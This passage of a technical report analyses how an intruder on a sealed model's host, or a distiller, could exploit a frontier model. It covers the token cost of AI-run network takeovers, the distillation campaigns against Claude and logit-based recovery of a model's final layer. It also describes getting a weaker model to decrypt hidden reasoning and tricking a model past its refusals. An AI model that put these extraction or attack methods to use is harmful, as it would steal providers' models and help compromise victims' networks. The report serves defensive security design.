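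### Other customers' prompts

When prompts cross the host in readable form, the intruder can also collect other users' prompts. These may be the most valuable thing on the machine, because they can include contracts, medical notes and unreleased source code. If the service stores prompts for 30 days, as Azure does by default, an intruder who reached the stored data could also read prompts from the month before the break-in.

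An intruder can do even more damage by reading the model's answers to customers. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anyone who read those answers as they left the module would have had a list of Firefox's flaws before users received the fixes. Nobody has reported such a theft. The intruder would not have needed to write any prompts, and a cap on the number of requests would not have prevented the theft, because all the requests were legitimate. Encryption between the customer and the module prevents this, as long as the customer's own computer is secure.

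### How many tokens a harmful task needs

An intruder can get an abusive image or an explanation of a software flaw with a single request to the model. Breaking into a company's network takes many requests, because the model has to work as an agent. Software repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results.

AISI's easier cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the two lower difficulty levels and 50 million for the two higher ones. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

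A harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI's accompanying paper also covers the cost of such attempts, though not for Mythos. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites the paper in reporting that the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, used 100 million tokens over about ten hours and cost roughly $80. The attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. Its cost works out to only 80 cents per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens were earlier text reread at each step, which providers charge less for. Mythos costs five times as much per token, so a similar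 attempt would cost about $400.

If each attempt uses k tokens and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens up to the first success is k/p. For The Last Ones, k is at most 100 million and p is about 0.3, so

k/p = 100 million / 0.3 ≈ 333 million tokens,

or around $1,300 at the estimated price. Ten attempts are a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, which puts the expected total between about 150 million and 1.5 billion tokens.

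These figures could overstate the budget an intruder needs. The 100 million is a cap, and a successful attempt may have finished well below it. Newer models also get further on the same budget. A later version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI's simulated networks had no one defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already got into. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking models succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time against passive networks, but 0 to 55 percent of the time when other AI models defended the networks. In one scenario, based on military intelligence, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. Against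 a defence like that, using more tokens may not help the attacker.

Even so, the amounts are small beside what thieves of model access already take. In less than eight hours, thieves ran up a bill of nearly a million dollars for a single victim, which is the cost of about 2,500 attempts at The Last Ones at $400 each. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that a thief using two billion tokens a day might show up as a spike, while one using much less might go unnoticed. One attempt a day at a simulated takeover would use a twentieth of those two billion tokens. On a host that serves many customers, an intruder with a single target probably does not need to use the model heavily enough to stand out.

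### What stolen weights would add

An intruder who could use a sealed model for a year would have it for much of its useful life. Someone who steals the weights can use them indefinitely, but the model loses much of its value with time. Expert-level challenges that no model could solve until April 2025 were mostly within reach of Mythos Preview a year later. A thief who keeps a leading model for five years has, for most of that time, a model that anyone can match or beat. Intruders can also keep their access for a surprisingly long time. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* notes that UNC6508, a group Google links to China, kept its access to some research networks for more than a year.

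A thief who has a copy of the weights can't necessarily run the model at high volume either. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight, so the thief needs a costly server with many GPUs to run it at all. An intruder on a host already has that server, which the owner has set up and paid for. But the owner's customers use it too, and they will notice their requests slowing down if the intruder takes too much of its capacity. The intruder may well get more out of the model than the thief over a few days, but over a year a well-funded thief can add hardware and overtake the intruder.

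Privacy from the owner is a clearer advantage of having the weights, and some attackers appear to value it highly. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508 is suspected of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download, on cloud machines it had broken into. This would have kept its prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services. The group may also have wanted to save money or keep its work close to the stolen data, but if privacy was the reason, it was willing to give up the best commercial models for it. An intruder on a sealed model's host can delete the host's logs but can never be sure that the module or another machine isn't also counting its queries.

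The biggest difference is that the thief can fine-tune away the model's refusals. The intruder has to find a prompt that gets around them for each new kind of request, and the model may do a worse job when it has been tricked into helping. How much this matters depends on the task. An intruder who wants help with a weapon will have real trouble if the model refuses such requests. But if the model routinely looks for software flaws for legitimate customers, there is no obvious reason it would refuse the same request from an intruder.

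An intruder loses access to the model when the victim discovers the break-in and shuts it down, whereas a thief who has copied the weights can keep using them. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims discovering the break-ins and revoking their keys. Resellers then switch to other stolen accounts. Such accounts are plentiful for a popular commercial model, but an intruder who loses the only compromised host of a restricted model may have no other way to use it.

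Running the model without stealing its weights therefore does nearly as much harm as theft when the task is short, the model doesn't refuse it and the result outlasts the access. Such tasks include finding an exploitable flaw, breaking into a particular network and making abusive images. The intruders in Adobe's systems went undetected for 49 days after their first known signature. At one attempt a day for 49 days, an intruder using a model as capable as Mythos Preview could expect to completely take over about 15 networks as poorly defended as AISI's simulated one. Stealing the weights would let the intruder continue after day 49, but it wouldn't add to the harm already done to those 15 networks.

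Theft of the weights is much worse than use of the sealed model when the harm depends on keeping the model. A criminal service that sells unrestricted answers for years needs weights it can modify and run where the owner can't reach them. So does a government that wants a model for daily intelligence work and cannot risk losing it during a crisis. An intruder with such plans has reason to save all the sealed model's answers and train a replacement on them.

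## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and outsiders can distil a model even if they can only query it.

### From prompts to a trained student

An attacker rarely starts with an untrained student. It is easier to take a capable open-weight model and add the abilities it lacks.

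The attacker first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student will learn. To copy a teacher's programming skill, the attacker needs programming tasks that the teacher can do and the student can't. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that suitable prompts are costly to produce in large numbers. The attacker usually wants the teacher to write out its reasoning too, because the steps show the student how to break a problem down.

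Next, the attacker sends the prompts, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. A program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution, or run tests on code. The attacker does this filtering on their own computers, where the teacher's owner can't see it or interfere.

The student then trains on the answers that remain. An answer is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Let hₜ be everything before position t, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. Given hₜ, the student assigns a probability q to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

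L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | hₜ)

The loss is small if the student gave each token in the teacher's answer a high probability. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the student gave it 0.9.

An attacker who can also see the teacher's own probabilities p, which come from its logits (its scores for every possible next token), can train the student to match all of them:

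L_prob = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | hₜ) log q(v | hₜ)

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when q equals p everywhere.

If the teacher draws each token at random according to p, L_text equals L_prob on average, so both losses push the student towards the same target. But a text answer contains only one draw per position. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90 percent of the time, "Sydney" 6 percent and "Melbourne" 1 percent. One text answer will probably show only "Canberra". To estimate the 1 percent to within about a tenth of its value, the attacker would need to repeat the query about 10,000 times. The full list of probabilities provides that value and the probability of every other token in one query.

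Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities requires both models to split text into the same tokens, or the attacker has to translate between their vocabularies, whereas training on the teacher's text works with any student.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The student attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This takes a lot of computing power but no further answers from the teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, but they had the resources to test this combination only on students with up to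 3 billion weights.

Their explanation is that distillation makes a student more likely to find a correct answer somewhere in many attempts, even if its first attempt is often wrong. Reinforcement learning needs these successes, because it has nothing to reinforce if the student never solves a certain kind of problem. If distillation raises the student's chance of success on each attempt to 2 percent, a batch of 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one correct answer. The teacher's answers therefore only need to make the student good enough to improve through reinforcement learning.

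### The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

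MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, which it used to target Claude's ability to write software as an agent and to use and coordinate tools. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released another Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

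Moonshot's campaign involved over 3.4 million exchanges and targeted a broader range of abilities: reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Later, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but some of its requests were unusual. DeepSeek used Claude as the judge in reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a rubric. It also had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Other prompts asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from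 censored topics.

Each prompt in the campaigns could pass for an ordinary customer's. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

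To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product roadmap.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but its post describes the evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. Even so, the post gives specific details, and other American companies have described similar activity.

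### Later disclosures and the replies

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Libon and colleagues add that OpenAI said DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers that hid their origin. Google also published a report on distillation attempts early in the year.

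Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies. Its counts cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
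| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 a day per account, which a busy company might send for legitimate reasons. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic had already reported nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). The June and September counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

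Several companies also collected other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company to save the reseller's customers' exchanges with American models. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

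The White House also took up the accusations, in an April warning covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun, and lists the models each targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", as quoted by CyberScoop.

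The accused have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. Javaheri and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted similar allegations in 2025. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that distillation is a common technique and that the allegations are meant to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't explain the accounts opened under false identities.

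Chinese officials made a similar defence in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. A US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* said they were willing to act against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table". The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November, when Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

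### What a compromised host adds

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by three things. The query budget Q is the total number of requests the attacker can send to the teacher. The data budget D is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile P describes what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the answer, and what the attacker gets back. Nothing the attacker does on their own computers counts against either budget.

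Q and D are separate because an attacker's strategy depends on which is larger. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 requests can send each prompt four times and keep the best answer. One with 20,000 prompts and 5,000 requests has to choose which prompts to send. Libon and colleagues devised the scheme to compare defences, but it is also convenient for comparing an ordinary customer with an intruder who controls the host.

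The number of queries a customer can make depends on money, quotas and how long their accounts last before being banned. An intruder on the host has no account to ban, no bill to pay and no payment details that could link one request to another. The signals that exposed the 2026 campaigns are therefore mostly missing, unless the sealed module counts queries itself.

The host's hardware, the dwell time and any cap on outgoing data still limit the intruder, and together they determine how many days a campaign takes. The fraudulent accounts have an advantage because they can draw on a provider's entire fleet of machines. An intruder who holds one host probably can't come close to Alibaba's 3 million exchanges a day.

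The data budget may grow more than the query budget. If prompts cross the host in readable form, the intruder can save real customers' requests together with the model's answers. These don't count against the query budget because the customers sent them. Xiaomi, Moonshot and DeepSeek all used their own customers' conversations to get training data out of Claude, which suggests that such prompts are valuable. Real prompts reflect what people want from a model, and a company's unreleased code may contain problems that no public collection has. Many prompts will still be too easy or repetitive to teach the student much, and the intruder can't read any that customers have encrypted.

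The interface profile depends on what the provider has placed inside the seal. Many providers have restricted customers' access to token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also stopped letting customers write the beginning of the model's answer. These restrictions limit an intruder on the host only if the module enforces them. If the module outputs logits and the host's software picks the next token, the intruder can train a student with L_prob. If the summariser runs on the host, the intruder can read the full reasoning.

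The full reasoning may be worth only a little more to an attacker than the summaries. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the summaries into plausible full reasoning, then trained a student on the result. After reinforcement learning, that student did about as well as one trained on the real reasoning. This held for an open teacher and for two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The experiments covered only mathematics and a student with 3 billion weights, so the finding may not apply to a leading laboratory's models. If it does, seeing the full reasoning mainly saves the attacker the minor work of expanding the summaries.

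An intruder who compromises the host must also still do most of the work of copying the model. They need a student model to start from, computers to train it on and the skill to run reinforcement learning. The text of the answers is no better than what a customer would get.

Breaking into a host is therefore a hard way to get answers from a model on general sale, since resellers offer them in bulk. It makes more sense for a restricted model, which someone could distil only with an approved user's access or a compromised host. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, a newer model that is also closed to the public.

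### How much ability transfers

Anthropic says its own research found large gains from distillation in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says the gains spread to other areas, so a student model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if its training examples contain little about either. The September report gives no scores for these experiments, so the claims are hard to evaluate.

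*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes a smaller experiment. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about half as many. Jiang trained the student on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on general tasks. The student then solved 67.8 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, and 91.5 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval+. It scored 8.20 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10.

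These scores are good, but they don't show how much the student gained, because it was already a capable model and all ten of Jiang's experiments trained it on some version of the teacher's answers. Comparing the experiments is more informative. When Jiang removed the reasoning and trained the student on the final answers alone, its mathematics score was only 31.4 percent, but its programming score did not fall. In programming, the answer is itself the worked solution, so the student lost little when the reasoning was removed.

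The gap of 36 percentage points in the mathematics result probably overstates what the student learned from the teacher. The student could already reason before the experiment, and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop. The gap probably combines that loss with what the student gained from the teacher's reasoning, so it doesn't by itself show that most of what transfers is in the reasoning.

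Javaheri and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that distillation helps, because they compared students with and without it. The teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-14B already trained with reinforcement learning, and both students were the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. After both students went through reinforcement learning, the one that had first trained on the teacher's reasoning did clearly better on two hard mathematics tests.

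Researchers have also tried the method with commercial teachers and much larger students. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. This produced 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The same answers can train any number of students. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's February report, involved 150,000 exchanges, about 15 times as many as Jiang used.

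But none of this shows how much of a rival company's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and the advisory's wording is even stronger. Their evidence is mainly about how much the companies collected. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

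There are decent reasons to think the role of distillation is overstated. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone. Reinforcement learning also takes more computation than any other part of training after the initial stage, and a company has to do it on its own chips. According to the Reuters review, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A large role for distillation also fits poorly with the February figures for DeepSeek, which was the most famous of the three companies but accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges.

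That last argument has become weaker, since Anthropic counted over 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Companies with strong researchers also kept going to a lot of trouble to get Claude's answers, which they would probably not have done if the answers were useless. Most likely, distillation saves an able laboratory time and money on skills where the teacher model is ahead, but the laboratory still has to do most of the work itself. An intruder without such a laboratory would get less from the same answers.

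### What the student lacks

Someone who steals the weights has the teacher's full ability as soon as they have the hardware to run the model, while a student takes time to train and usually ends up weaker. But a small student that does one job well is much cheaper to run than a stolen model with a trillion weights.

The student also learns only from the answers the attacker collected. General reasoning may carry over to new subjects, but an obscure fact that never appeared in those answers can't. The attacker therefore has to think of a subject before losing access to the original model, and afterwards can rely only on the student's own knowledge. With stolen weights, they could still ask the original model about a new subject years later.

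Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals and keep its dangerous abilities, but a distiller can't collect an answer that the teacher refuses to give. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less well protected. An intruder on the host would face only the safeguards inside the seal. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, so it may answer dangerous requests that the teacher would refuse.

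Cutting off the intruder stops new answers, but the student model can keep improving through reinforcement learning. MiniMax's quick move to a newer Claude model suggests that distillers value continued access, because a student trained on last year's teacher falls behind.

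## Limiting what each answer reveals

A sealed module can leak its secret through commands that work as designed. Researchers found this in hardware security modules (HSMs) long before anyone sealed a model, and those attacks suggest what a sealed model should not output.

### Permitted commands that exposed PINs and keys

When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, an HSM at the bank checks it. In one common scheme, the HSM encrypts the account number with a secret key and takes the first four digits of the result. These digits are hexadecimal (0 to 9 and A to F), so the HSM uses a conversion table to turn each one into a decimal digit. It then compares the four decimal digits with the typed PIN and answers yes or no.

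Guessing a four-digit PIN with this command should take about 5,000 tries on average. But the host supplied the conversion table with each request, and in 2003 Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński of the University of Cambridge described how a dishonest bank employee could exploit that. The employee changes the table's 7s to 1s and all its other entries to 0s, then submits 0000 as the trial PIN, which the HSM accepts only if the real PIN contains no 7. Ten such requests, one per digit, reveal which digits the PIN contains, leaving at most 36 possible PINs. With better-chosen tables, the attack needed about 15 requests on average.

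The second attack concerns PKCS#11, a standard set of commands for cryptographic devices. Its wrap command encrypts one key under another and outputs the result, so that an organisation can back keys up or move them between devices. Its decrypt command takes encrypted data and returns the readable version. Either command would have been safe without the other, but Jolyon Clulow pointed out in 2003 that an intruder can combine them to extract a key. The intruder wraps key A under key B, then asks the device to decrypt the result with B as if it were ordinary data, and the device returns A in readable form.

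Forbidding any key from both wrapping and decrypting is not enough on some devices, because an intruder could change a key's permitted uses or import the same key twice with different permissions. In 2010, Bortolozzo and colleagues tested 17 commercial devices with an automated tool. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight offered very few functions.

One of these devices lets the host choose the conversion table and the other lets it choose how a key is used, which is too much choice. This is a good argument for the minimal interface that Gekker and colleagues propose for the SWM. Commercial language models once had a similar problem, because customers could see and adjust the scores behind each answer.

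### Recovering a layer from the logits

In its last step, a language model turns a hidden vector, a list of h numbers computed from the text so far, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) writes this as

logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g is the whole model up to the last step, and W is a fixed matrix with v rows and h columns, where v is the size of the vocabulary and h is the length of the hidden vector. Because v is much larger than h, the model outputs a long list of numbers computed from a much shorter one.

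Take a toy model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden vector of two numbers. The secret rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). An intruder sends three prompts and sees only the logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third list of logits equals the first plus twice the second. Every further prompt would also give some combination of the first two lists, so the intruder can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. They also learn that token C's logit is always A's plus B's, and that D's is always twice A's minus B's.

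The intruder can now use the first two lists as the columns of a matrix with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This matrix equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The intruder can't work out the unknown matrix, because a model that used the recovered matrix in place of W, with its hidden vectors changed to match, would give the same logits for every prompt. The intruder has therefore recovered W up to a linear transformation.

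*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this structure against commercial models. For less than $20, it recovered the whole final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and confirmed that their hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. It also found the exact vector size for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's vector size at about 4,096 and the cost of the queries at under $1,000.

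OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could use a large bias to push an unlikely token into the visible list, read its probability and then correct for the bias. Repeating this for other tokens revealed the complete list of logits. As with wrapping and decrypting, the leak came from combining two features. A provider can prevent it by reporting probabilities as they were before the bias, or by withdrawing either feature. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers restricted token probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

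Not all providers have withdrawn access to logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that still expose the top 20 scores, and vLLM, a popular program for running models, can return any number. The paper describes small classifiers trained on these scores to predict attributes of the input that the prompt had not asked about. The classifiers did better than chance on many attributes, even with only the scores that a realistic interface returns. On a compromised host, logits could therefore reveal something about a customer's input even if the customer had encrypted it.

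Finlayson and colleagues also used the structure of the logits to identify which model had produced an output and to detect certain kinds of update. *Pandora's White-Box* used the final matrix to test whether a given text had been in the training data. None of these leaks comes close to stealing the model. If a model has a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 16,000 numbers, the final matrix holds 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The method works on that matrix because the last step is a plain multiplication. The rest of the model, g, has many layers with nonlinear operations between them, which simple algebra on the outputs does not undo.

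### Choosing the token inside the seal

To limit what each answer reveals, a sealed model can choose each token inside the seal and release only text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full list of 16-bit logits takes up 1.6 million bits, while the chosen token carries at most 17. An intruder can still estimate probabilities by repeating a prompt, but this takes thousands of queries for an unlikely token, compared with one query if the logits were released.

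The module must also control how it chooses each token. Suppose it always picks the highest-scoring token but lets the host add a bias to any token's score. The intruder can raise the bias on "Sydney" until the module outputs "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", and the bias at that point equals the gap between their logits. If the gap lies between 0 and 40, 12 queries are enough to measure it to within 0.01, because each query halves the remaining range. For a model with a hidden vector the size of babbage's and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, measuring the final matrix this way would take around 1.2 billion queries, compared with about 2,000 if the module returned complete logits. The module can remove the leak completely by refusing the bias.

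Models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the host supplies the random number, an intruder can vary it and find the exact points at which the chosen token changes, which reveals the probabilities. The module should therefore generate its own random numbers and keep them secret. If the model is too large for one module, the modules also have to encrypt the hidden vectors they send each other, since a hidden vector reveals at least as much as the logits computed from it.

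Withholding token probabilities affects some honest users. Their applications use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, for example to decide whether a person should check its classification of a document. The module could return a coarse confidence label such as "high" or "low" instead. Most uses of a language model need only the text, so the loss is small.

Releasing only text does not prevent distillation. To make distillation harder, the provider has to remove useful material from the text or spoil it.

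### Hiding the reasoning

Removing the model's reasoning from its answers is the most useful restriction. Jiang tested nine ways of altering a teacher model's answers, and this was the only one that substantially hurt the student model. It did so only in mathematics, and the student trained on the answers exactly as it received them.

Returning summaries of the reasoning protects much less, because an attacker can have a weak model expand them. In Javaheri and colleagues' test with an open teacher, a student trained only with reinforcement learning scored 17.3 and 14.8 percent on two hard mathematics tests. First training the student on the teacher's full reasoning raised the scores to 23.6 and 19.4 percent, while first training it on expanded summaries raised them to 22.5 and 21.0 percent. On easier problems, the student scored 36.7 percent with expanded summaries and 48.7 percent with full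 reasoning, although a second round of training closed that gap.

The benefit came from the summaries, not the weak model that expanded them. When that model wrote its own reasoning without seeing the summaries, the student gained nothing. Training directly on the summaries did not help after reinforcement learning either. The summaries gave the student's builders the steps to take, and the weak model could fill in the rest.

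Some providers also return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer can send it back with the next request for the model to continue from. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack in which Panfilov and colleagues attached this encrypted reasoning to a request to a weaker model from the same family and got that model to output it as plain text. Javaheri and colleagues used a variant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For more than 99 percent of questions, the length of the extracted text matched the length the provider had reported. Google had already blocked the attack for Gemini.

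This closely resembles the PKCS#11 attack. The provider exports a secret in encrypted form, and another permitted command decrypts it for someone who should not see it. A sealed module can prevent this by keeping the reasoning inside and giving the host only a reference number, or by encrypting the reasoning so that only the same model in the same conversation can use it. Even then, the weaker model could leak the reasoning if it could be tricked into repeating what it reads, so the safest design never lets a differently trained model decrypt hidden reasoning.

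Summaries are still somewhat useful because they can keep memorised passwords out of the model's visible reasoning, and they add a step to the attacker's work. But Javaheri and colleagues argue convincingly that an answer detailed enough to teach a person how to prove a theorem can also train a student model.

### Altering the answers to spoil distillation

Rewording complete answers, or making some of them wrong, does little to stop a student model from learning from them. When Jiang had a second model rewrite the answers as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4 percent in mathematics, compared with 67.8 percent when trained on the original answers. Jiang also replaced 30 percent of the answers with wrong ones, which lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but had little effect on its mathematics or programming. This small protection isn't worth having,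 because no paying customer would accept a service that deliberately answers 30 percent of questions wrongly.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more precise. It changes how the teacher picks tokens, favouring those that would do the most harm to a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student model the attacker will use, so it estimates the harm with its own small proxy model.

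The provider first computes the direction g in which a small change to the proxy's weights would raise its loss on some set of tasks fastest. For each token y that the teacher might write next, it then computes

Δ(y) = [log q₊(y) − log q₋(y)] / 2ε

Here q₊(y) is the probability that the proxy gives the token after a tiny step of size ε in direction g, and q₋(y) is the probability after the same step in the opposite direction. If Δ(y) is positive, the token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at the tasks. Training a student to write that token should therefore push it in the harmful direction. The teacher picks its token with probability proportional to

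exp[(1/τ) log p(y) + λΔ(y)]

The teacher's ordinary probability of y is p(y). The temperature τ controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is 0, the teacher samples as usual.

Suppose that τ is 1, λ is 0.1, and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70 percent and "however" 30 percent. If Δ is 0 for "so" and 10 for "however", the defence multiplies the weight of "however" by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability to 54 percent after normalisation. If the teacher had given "however" only 1 percent, the same multiplication would raise it to less than 3 percent. The defence therefore changes the probabilities most where the teacher gives more than one word a substantial chance.

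The defence also damages the teacher's answers. Libon and colleagues examined settings of λ up to 0.107, at which the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. At the strongest of these settings, the teacher's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than normal, and the student's accuracy fell by about 40 percent, to below its level before distillation. Some altered answers were visibly strange. One correctly worked out how long a man spends with his dog, then repeated "xD" dozens of times. The defence also has to run the proxy twice for every token, and in a sealed deployment the proxy would have to be inside the seal.

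### Antidistillation sampling against attackers who adapt

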